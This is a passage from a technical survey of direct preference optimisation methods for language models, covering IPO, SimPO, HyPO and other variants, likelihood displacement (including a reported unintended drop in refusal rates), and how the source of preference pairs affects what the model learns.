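The "no limit" entry in the table motivated IPO. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. The target policy then gives y_l a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain and has no effect when they are perfectly certain.

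People rarely agree unanimously on which response is better, but preference datasets often make it look as if they do. If 80% of people would prefer y_w and three people label the pair, all three will choose y_w about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every observed preference rate is 100%. A separate reward model is trained on the same data, but Azar and colleagues argue that regularisation keeps it from fitting infinite reward gaps, and that this underfitting protects the policy. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model.

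IPO keeps the KL penalty of the usual objective but replaces the reward with the probability that the policy's response beats one from the sampling distribution μ, which can't exceed one. With a uniform reference model and two responses, one of which is always preferred, the optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, whereas under DPO the probability is 1 for all three values of β.

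Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem with three responses (a, b and c) and one label per pair, where a beat b and c, and b beat c. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO put all its probability on a at every strength of regularisation, while IPO stayed near the reference model when regularisation was strong.

The fix makes the optimal policy depend on μ, because IPO scores each response against alternatives drawn from μ. A response can look good against weak alternatives but mediocre against strong ones. With DPO, if preferences truly follow the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, the optimum is π* for any μ that covers all responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's dependence on μ to separate the effect of the sampling distribution from that of the reference model.

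IPO's benefit has been hard to find on language models. Meng and colleagues tuned both IPO and DPO on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3 to 7 points below DPO's on every model. The most likely reason is that training usually stops long before any margin becomes extreme, so a short run may never get near the optimum that Azar and colleagues correctly describe. They also mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting.

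### What the reference model buys and costs

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of the handicap that SLiC gives to long responses. A long response has a low probability under both the policy and the reference model, so the effect of length mostly cancels in their ratio. Some bias remains. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability in trained models and found 0.82 for a loss that used summed log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for SimPO, which divides the sum by length.

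The reference model adds modestly to training time and memory use. In Meng and colleagues' tests, training without one took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. DPO can also get much of the memory saving by running the reference model separately.

The more serious complaint is that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, while generation depends on the policy alone. Separate the margin into two parts:

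m = β(Δ_π − Δ_ref)

Here Δ_π is log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model. For the pair at −42 and −40, Δ_ref is −2, so the reference model gives the dispreferred response a log-probability 2 nats (natural-log units) higher. After training moves the pair to −41.5 and −40.5, Δ_π is −1. The margin is positive, so DPO counts the pair as ranked correctly, even though the policy would still produce the dispreferred response e ≈ 2.7 times as often as the preferred one.

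Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared total probabilities on a set of human preferences. Two public models trained with DPO gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly.

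Whether this is a fault depends on β. Chen and colleagues show that a perfectly optimised policy satisfies

Δ_π = Δ_ref + (1/β) log(α/(1 − α))

where α is the share of people who prefer y_w. If 73% prefer it, the logarithm is about 1. For the example pair at β = 1, the ideal Δ_π is then −2 + 1 = −1, exactly where the policy already stands. The policy favours the dispreferred response because the KL penalty asks it to stay close to a reference model that does. At β = 0.1, though, the ideal Δ_π is +8, and the order should have reversed.

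In practice, models are much closer to the second case. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with perfect optimisation, the two DPO models would have ranked 90% to 100% of the pairs correctly, depending on β. The KL penalty therefore explains little of the gap between that range and 42%.

Slow progress on pairs with a large initial deficit probably explains more. Suppose the preferred response is 40 tokens longer than the other, at −1.4 nats per token, so it starts 56 nats behind. At β = 0.1, the margin must reach 5.6 before the policy gives it the higher probability, and by then the gradient weight has fallen to 0.004. IPO restricts the margin more, because its loss is zero at a margin of one half. At β = 0.1, it would leave the order wrong for any pair with a deficit of more than 5 nats.

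It is less clear that training should reverse these orders. It may be right for a long, good answer to have a lower total probability than a short, bad one, because there are so many ways to write a long answer. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning, ranked only 40% of the pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference model.

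### Dropping the reference model, or part of it

SimPO removes the reference model altogether. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

This is DPO's logistic loss applied to RRHF's average log-probabilities, with a target margin γ that the preferred response must exceed. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. In the example pair, the averages per token were −1.4 and −2.0. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the quantity inside σ is −2.8 + 4.0 − 1 = 0.2, the loss is 0.60 and the weight is 0.45. If people had preferred the other response, the loss would be 2.31 and the weight 0.90. SimPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, from the first step onwards.

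SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on the four models where IPO fell behind DPO. The target margin, γ, contributed 4.7 points on one model and 1.2 on another. Raising γ kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but beyond some point the model's answers got worse, which is more evidence that better ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better answers.

Meng and colleagues say that SimPO eliminates the mismatch between training and generation, but this is true only for average log-probability. As with RRHF, a response can score higher than another under SimPO and still be less probable.

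Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data. They measured a reasonably small KL divergence and saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they accept that a policy could reach a low loss and still degenerate. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) raises a related concern that the target margin γ keeps increasing the model's confidence in responses it already ranks correctly, whether or not they are factually grounded. DPO's logistic loss also does this, so γ worsens an existing problem.

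Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, use the reference model only on pairs where it agrees with the label. They call a pair *pessimistic* if the reference model favours the dispreferred response, and describe DPO's problem on such pairs as "premature satisfaction". In their example, with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_π = −1, DPO's weight has already dropped to 0.12 although the policy still favours the dispreferred response.

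Their method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). This changes the margin in the example from 2 to −1 and raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. For pairs that aren't pessimistic, HyPO is identical to DPO. The example uses β = 1, which makes the effect look larger than it usually is. At β = 0.1, the same change raises the weight only from 0.45 to 0.52, so HyPO must get most of its benefit from pairs with a much more negative Δ_ref.

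Using a better reference model doesn't solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, were pessimistic even under a reference model trained with SimPO.

With identical settings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO raised the share of pairs in the right order from DPO's 55.9% to 60.4%. Its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons, with almost the same training time. The gain is real but moderate. The paper's headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO comes from a version that also uses the SimPO-trained reference model and an added target margin. On two Llama 3 models, this full version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, a little over half of which came from replacing Δ_ref.

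The same experiments suggest that a good reference model is worth keeping, but an ordinary one may not be. With its SimPO-trained reference, HyPO beat SimPO on all four main models, by 0.5 to 5.5 points in length-adjusted win rate. With the ordinary SFT model as its reference, it scored slightly below SimPO on both Llama models (29.3% against 30.7%, and 45.3% against 46.0%).

HyPO also loses some benefits of the reference model. A reference model often favours the dispreferred response because it is shorter. HyPO stops correcting for length in exactly those pairs, which could push the policy towards long answers. This may have happened on one of the four models, where HyPO's win rate fell from 47.9% to 38.9% after adjustment for length. A reference model can also favour the dispreferred response because the label is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may then amplify the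 error. HyPO also loses the link to π*, since the derivation of DPO requires the same reference model for every pair.

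## What the losses leave free: probability that moves elsewhere

Apart from the fine-tuning terms in SLiC-HF and RRHF, the losses described so far depend only on the gap between a pair's two scores. Such a loss can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the dispreferred response falls further. For example, DPO with β = 0.1 might move the earlier pair, with log-probabilities of −42 for the preferred response and −40 for the other, to −43 and −50. The log ratios to the reference model are then −1 and −10, so the margin is 0.9 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.341, but the preferred response is 37% as probable as before. Raising the preferred response to −33 and leaving the other at −40 would give the same loss.

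Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name *likelihood displacement* to a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training, even as the loss falls. Several groups had already noticed it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a typical course in which the probability of the preferred response first rises slowly and then declines, while that of the dispreferred response falls throughout.

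Probabilities sum to one, so if some responses lose probability, others must gain it. The two responses in the example had almost no probability to begin with, since e^(−40) is about 4 × 10^(−18). The concern is that the same update also changes the probabilities of many similar responses, and the loss has no term that controls where that probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a response that never appears in the data gets no preference signal.

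### A counterexample with three responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible responses and a dataset containing one pair, in which y₁ was preferred to y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

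If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, so a policy that answers y₃ nine times out of ten and y₁ the rest of the time has the same loss as one that always answers y₁. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the same pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

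The second half of that result depends on the reference model giving y₃ zero probability, which rules out y₃ for PPO, but real language models give every response some probability.

Suppose the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. The DPO loss wouldn't change, and the second row would still minimise it. But PPO could now reach that solution too, because the data don't constrain the reward of y₃. At β = 0.1, a reward only 0.61 above that of y₁ would make y₃ nine times as likely as y₁. With nonzero reference probabilities and a flexible enough reward model, the two methods have the same set of possible solutions.

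PPO and DPO differ in how they determine the probability of y₃. PPO samples y₃ during training, a reward model scores it by generalising from the responses the model was trained on, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from producing it too often. DPO never samples y₃, so the probability of y₃ depends on side effects of updates to y₁ and y₂.

Displacement doesn't need a zero reference probability either. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The KL divergence is a sum with one term per response, π log(π/π_ref). A term is negative when π is below π_ref, and lowest when π is 1/e of π_ref. In the full sum, the terms for other responses more than offset the negative ones, but the weaker objective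 omits the terms for responses outside the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any in it, the optimal policy for the weaker objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. The loss can't rule out such a policy, though training won't necessarily find it.

Xu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with eight prompts, eight responses, and small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. The best response to each prompt was known, and the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses too high a reward, but PPO with its KL penalty still gave them low probability. This fits the argument above, because the uncovered response that DPO made more likely had an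 ordinary probability under the reference model. But the experiment is far from a language model, where responses share tokens and an update to one affects many others.

### How the preferred response loses probability

DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response only if its downward push on the dispreferred response also affects the preferred one. Razin and colleagues showed this effect using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model to answer with the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

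| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

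Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse. In this experiment, it was catastrophic when the two tokens had similar meanings. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the fine-tuning stage. The experiment rules out most of these causes because it used only one prompt and single-token responses, and the effect also appeared in models that hadn't gone through the fine-tuning stage.

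The cause is how a model turns its internal state into probabilities. The network computes a vector h, the hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each token z has its own vector W_z, and its score is the inner product of W_z and h. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the preferred and dispreferred responses are single tokens w and l, the softmax's normalising constant cancels, so a DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This raises the score of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction.

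A one-dimensional example shows how this can favour the wrong token. Yes is at +1, No at −1 and the more emphatic Never at −2, so the direction from Never to No is also the direction of Yes. The probabilities start at 0.05 for Yes, 0.85 for No and 0.10 for Never. If training raises h by 2, the scores change by +2, −2 and −4, and the probabilities become 0.76, 0.24 and 0.004. The model now prefers No to Never by a wider margin, but it usually answers Yes. In a real model, the token vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training, but Razin and colleagues find the same tendency in their analysis.

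For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. If two responses pass through similar internal states, pushing one down also pushes down the other. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. In a test on UltraFeedback, the preference pairs were ranked by score, and three models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In all three, the preferred responses lost more log-probability when the subset's scores were higher, and they gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

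### Training to refuse, and refusing less

In the same paper, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, a judge model labeled each one as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability towards compliance.

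To fix this, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates dropped again. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering discards most of the data, which wastes a lot of money if the responses were expensive to label. The waste may be smaller than it seems, because a preference between two acceptable refusals adds little to a model that should simply refuse.

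### When displacement is harmless

The objective can require the preferred response to become less probable. In the earlier example with four responses, suppose that a labeller sees only A and B and prefers B. The target policy lowers A from 0.50 to 0.146 and B from 0.30 to 0.238, because C and D have higher rewards. π* lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z, which was 1.23 in that example. So when both responses in a pair are mediocre, a drop in the preferred response's probability is not a sign of failure. But the comparison of A and B does not show that C and D should gain probability, so the model must learn this from other pairs or infer it by generalising.

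Displacement also does no harm if the probability goes to other wordings of the same answer. Razin and colleagues suspect that this is common in general instruction following, where DPO works well despite displacement. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the downward push even contributes to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on new inputs.

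Summary quality seems to depend on how long training lasts. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data. After the first, many preferred summaries had lost probability, but the DPO-trained model's summaries still beat the starting model's in 51.8% of comparisons. That rate fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Displacement may have contributed to the decline in quality, but it may also be a symptom of ordinary overfitting, which could explain part of the decline.

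Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, increases a response's effective β as its probability falls. It reduced displacement, and its win rate stayed at about 51% throughout, barely an improvement over the starting model. They used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO.

### Remedies in the loss

The simplest fix is a fine-tuning (cross-entropy) term on the preferred response, like those in SLiC-HF and RRHF:

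L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x)

Choosing α is difficult. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on the gradient of log π(y_w|x) starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows. With α = 1, the added term is 20 times as strong at the start and soon dominates. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, a deliberately extreme test. DPO alone lowered the log-probability of both the preferred and rejected responses. With the added term, the probability of the preferred responses approached one, and the policy moved far from the reference model.

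DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. With r̂_w and r̂_l for the two implicit rewards, its loss is

−log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l − λ max(0, −r̂_w))

In the example at −43 and −50, r̂_w is −0.1 and r̂_l is −1. With λ = 10, the penalty is 1, the quantity inside σ is −0.1 and the loss is 0.744. This is higher than the 0.693 at the start of training, so this change no longer lowers the loss.

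The penalty doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes. It is zero once the preferred response is back at its reference probability, and the loss can still approach its minimum through the dispreferred response alone. Even when the preferred response is below its reference probability, a large enough fall in the dispreferred response outweighs the penalty. If the dispreferred response dropped to −80 in the example, the loss would be only 0.054. In Cho and colleagues' toy task with four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive stopped the preferred responses from falling, but some responses outside the data still gained probability. In their language-model test, DPO-Positive raised the probability of the preferred responses and kept the trained model close to the reference model.

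Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. The mixture has a positive lower bound, so pushing the policy's probability for the dispreferred response towards zero can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. For a single pair, the loss has only one minimum, which puts all probability on the preferred response. This removes the ambiguity, but the result is generally not the target policy π* either.

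They compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with cross-entropy | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO has the highest score in every column, but most of the gaps are small. IFEval has 541 prompts and each method had one run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Each of the two older remedies scored below plain DPO in one column.

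DPO-Shift weakens the push on the dispreferred response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(r̂_w − f r̂_l)

They show that one such step raises the preferred response's probability more than a DPO step does if the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions. This was true of 71% of UltraFeedback's test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, but the reward margin is usually smaller. A factor f above 1 can ruin the model, which soon produced unreadable text at f = 1.05.

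At f = 0.95, the preferred responses in the test set were far more likely than under DPO, with an average log-probability per token of about −1.5 instead of −2.9. But the answers did not score higher on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers out of ten. They scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 with Llama 3, and tied at 6.88 with Qwen 2. Of the 16 fixed or changing factors that Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO with Llama 3 (best score 6.74) and three did with Qwen 2 (best score 7.04). They report clearer gains in direct comparisons, but the judge in those also considered how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that makes such answers more likely.

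So these remedies have the intended effect on the preferred response's probability, but that probability is a poor indicator of quality. Filtering had a much larger effect on refusals, which displacement had clearly damaged.

### On-policy pairs reduce one cause and can worsen another

There is good theoretical reason to expect less displacement when the dispreferred response comes from the policy. After the two responses diverge, DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred response's tokens in contexts that the preferred response doesn't share. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those other tokens gains most.

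Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 to make the last token less likely changes them to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The two middle tokens lose probability although nothing pushed on them directly. The same step against the most likely token gives 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.012, so the others all gain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the first case the squeezing effect and argues that on-policy training weakens it, because the model's own samples tend to be likely. For off-policy data, it proposes making the dispreferred responses more likely before DPO starts.

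The measurements are less clear-cut. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) trained a 33-billion-parameter model on maths problems with four combinations of response sources. The preferred responses were either the model's own or the dataset's solutions, and the dispreferred responses were either the model's own or a weaker model's. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token and the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, which was 44.5% before training.

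| Preferred from | Dispreferred from | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples | Own samples | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own samples | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Own samples | Weaker model | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Weaker model | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

With only on-policy responses, the probability of the dispreferred responses fell least, as the theory predicts. But this was also the only case in which the preferred responses lost probability, and it produced the best answers. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a larger fall of 0.05 per token, although its "own" samples came from the 33-billion-parameter version.

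Similarity can explain why, because two samples from one model tend to resemble each other more than a textbook solution resembles a weak model's attempt, and Razin and colleagues link similar pairs to displacement. Their refusal experiment fits this explanation. The pairs that made the models comply more were on-policy, while human-labelled responses from many other models caused no displacement.

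Reinforcement learning on fresh samples has the same problem in a milder form. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question, then raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse. On maths problems, some correct answers barely gained probability after an update, or lost it, mostly when the wrong answers were nearly right. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives an example from a search agent whose correct and incorrect attempts differed only in the final answer, "North Queensland Cowboys" versus "North Queensland".

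When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong answers entirely, correct answers gained much more probability, but average performance fell by 1.3%. They improved results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters by instead reducing the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most lowered the probability of correct ones.

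## Why the source of the responses can matter

Liu and colleagues make the main theoretical case for drawing pairs from the target policy in their paper on statistical rejection sampling. They argue that DPO can't estimate π* properly from pairs that other models produced. As a claim about maximum likelihood, this is mistaken, because under ideal conditions almost any source of pairs leads to the same π*. The source matters when data are limited, when the pairs miss important responses, or when the model can't fit the preferences exactly.

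### The maximum-likelihood argument

The argument has three premises:

1. DPO estimates π*, a probability distribution over responses.
2. The best data for estimating a distribution are samples from that distribution.
3. The available pairs come from elsewhere, either from the SFT model or from an unknown mix of models.

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is "not strictly MLE" even when the pairs come from the SFT model. They therefore want pairs from the target policy π*, or from the best available approximation to it, and use rejection sampling with a reward model to get them.

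The second premise is true of ordinary density estimation. A language model learns how common a phrase is from how often the phrase appears, so the samples have to come from the right distribution. In preference data, the labels carry the information. If μ produces two responses independently, the probability of a record in which y_w beat y_l is proportional to

μ(y_w|x) × μ(y_l|x) × σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

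The trainable policy appears only in the last factor, so maximising the likelihood over policies means minimising the DPO loss, whatever μ is. DPO is thus exact maximum likelihood for the labels, given the pairs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO as a problem of predicting preferences over some distribution of comparisons.

If the pairs came from π*, their frequencies would also carry information about π*. Full maximum likelihood would add log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) to the objective. Liu and colleagues' losses don't include these terms, so their method also fits only the labels.

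The preference equation doesn't depend on how the pair arose, so the source of the pairs can be chosen freely. The remaining question is whether pairs from π* are more useful than other pairs.

### One optimum for every source

Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the policy can represent any distribution, the data are unlimited, and μ gives every response a nonzero probability. The expected DPO loss is then a weighted average over pairs, with weights that depend on μ. The loss for each pair is lowest when the policy's predicted preference rate equals the true one. π* achieves this for all pairs at once, so the optimum doesn't depend on the weights.

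*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also proves the converse, that if every μ with full support gives the same optimum, preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof puts nearly all of μ on two responses, which forces the optimum to reproduce the true preference rate for that pair. A policy that is optimal for every such μ must therefore reproduce the rate for every pair, which is possible only if preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

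### Limited data

With a finite number of pairs, some sources are more informative than others. In the earlier example with four responses, the SFT model gives the two best, C and D, a combined probability of 0.20, so two independent samples both come from these two with probability 0.04. Under the target policy, this probability is about 0.38. Some of these pairs contain the same response twice and provide no preference information. Pairs that compare C with D make up 1.5% of pairs from the SFT model and 18.9% from the target policy.

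The table gives the expected errors with 1,000 pairs, calculated from the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression. The calculation assumes Bradley-Terry labels, β = 1 and a separate parameter for each response. Both true reward gaps are 1.

| Source of pairs | Share comparing C with D | Standard error of D − C reward gap | Standard error of B − A reward gap | KL divergence of π* from its estimate |
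|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1.5% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.0156 |
| Target policy | 18.9% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.0056 |
| All four equally likely | 12.5% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0055 |

Estimating π* equally well takes about 2.8 times as many pairs from the SFT model as from the target policy. This supports Liu and colleagues' recommendation, though not their reasoning. The SFT model's pairs are better for comparing A with B, but A and B have little probability under π*. Uniform sampling does marginally better than sampling from π*, so a distribution's own samples aren't always the best for estimating it from comparisons. Uniform sampling isn't an option for real language models, since nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish.

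Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*: the inputs in training have a different distribution from the inputs that matter later, but the relation between input and label is the same. Here the input is a pair of responses and the label is the winner. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that plain maximum likelihood on the available data is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the model can represent the true relation. Its error shrinks in proportion to

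Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where n is the number of training examples. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training inputs and the target inputs, and they measure how much a label reveals about the parameters. If the target inputs are pairs from π*, the trace in the four-response example is 3 when the training pairs also come from π* and about 8.7 when they come from the SFT model. The source therefore changes how many pairs one needs. But once the pairs are fixed and the model is correct, reweighting them can't improve much on the ordinary loss.

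The cost of a poor source can be large. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a lower bound for any method that sees only pairs from the base policy, which is the model before preference training. In the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of responses, the error in the parameters is at least of order

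√(C/n)

Here C is a coverage constant that is large when the base policy rarely samples the variation among responses that π* depends on. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and reaching the same error with a C 100 times as large takes 100 times as many. In the hardest cases, C grows roughly as e^R, where R limits how far the parameters of π* can be from those of the base policy. Under the paper's assumptions, on-policy DPO avoids this slow rate because each round of training improves the coverage of the next.

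The bound assumes an adversarially chosen base policy, so a typical SFT model may do much better. It also doesn't imply that the SFT model's own samples are better than other off-policy data. Kim and colleagues note that if another model supplied the pairs, that model's coverage replaces the base policy's. A stronger model might well cover π* better than the SFT model does. They also use experimental design theory to construct a sampler that removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds of data collection. This is further evidence that the most informative pairs need not come from π*.

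The source also affects training speed. In a simplified analysis, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* finds that one gradient step changes a response's implicit reward in proportion to both how often the response appears in the data and the gap between its true and predicted win rates. In the four-response example, the first step raises D's implicit reward about 3.6 times as much with pairs from the target policy as with pairs from the SFT model. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also studies how the sampler affects the speed at which DPO learns its implicit reward. If training stops early, the source may therefore change the final policy even when the optimum is the same.

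### Missing coverage

More data from the same source doesn't help with responses that the source never produces. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked how much coverage different methods need. They assume that the reference model produced the pairs, and define *global coverage* as the existence of a constant C such that

π(y|x) ≤ C π_ref(y|x)

for every policy π, every prompt and every response. Since π could put all its probability on one response, C must be at least 1 divided by the lowest reference probability of any response. That is 20 in the four-response example. For a language model that gives some response a log-probability of −40, it is more than 10¹⁷.

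With global coverage, DPO's objective is within order C√ε of the optimum, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on samples from the reference model. Song and colleagues show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, even if ε is small.

Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model produces only the first two. If DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both, the loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. At β = 1, each of the two responses has e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% of its probability under π*, and the third response receives the remaining 10%. At β = 0.1, the same error reduces each to 37% of its probability under π*, and the third response receives 63%. The reference model gives the third response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

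If the third response had a reference probability of e^(−40) instead of zero, the penalty would be finite. The response would contribute about 3.6 nats to the KL divergence at β = 1.

Online reinforcement learning needs only *partial coverage*. It measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so the policy incurs a penalty as soon as it starts producing the third response. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, so the reference model needs to cover only policies within that limit.

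This separates the two kinds of method in theory, but the practical difference may be smaller. At β = 0.1 and R′ = 3, the limit is 60 nats. A policy that always gives one response with a reference probability of e^(−60) meets this limit, so the constant in this guarantee can also be extremely large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence alone doesn't keep the constant small.

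Their experiment added a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The preference pairs were the same in both conditions, so at least part of the problem with offline pairs comes from how DPO affects responses outside the data, and fixing it doesn't necessarily require new preferences.

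### Models that cannot fit the preferences

Even with unlimited data and full coverage, the source of the responses still matters if the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preference rates. The optimum is then a compromise between fitting different pairs, and μ determines how much each pair counts.

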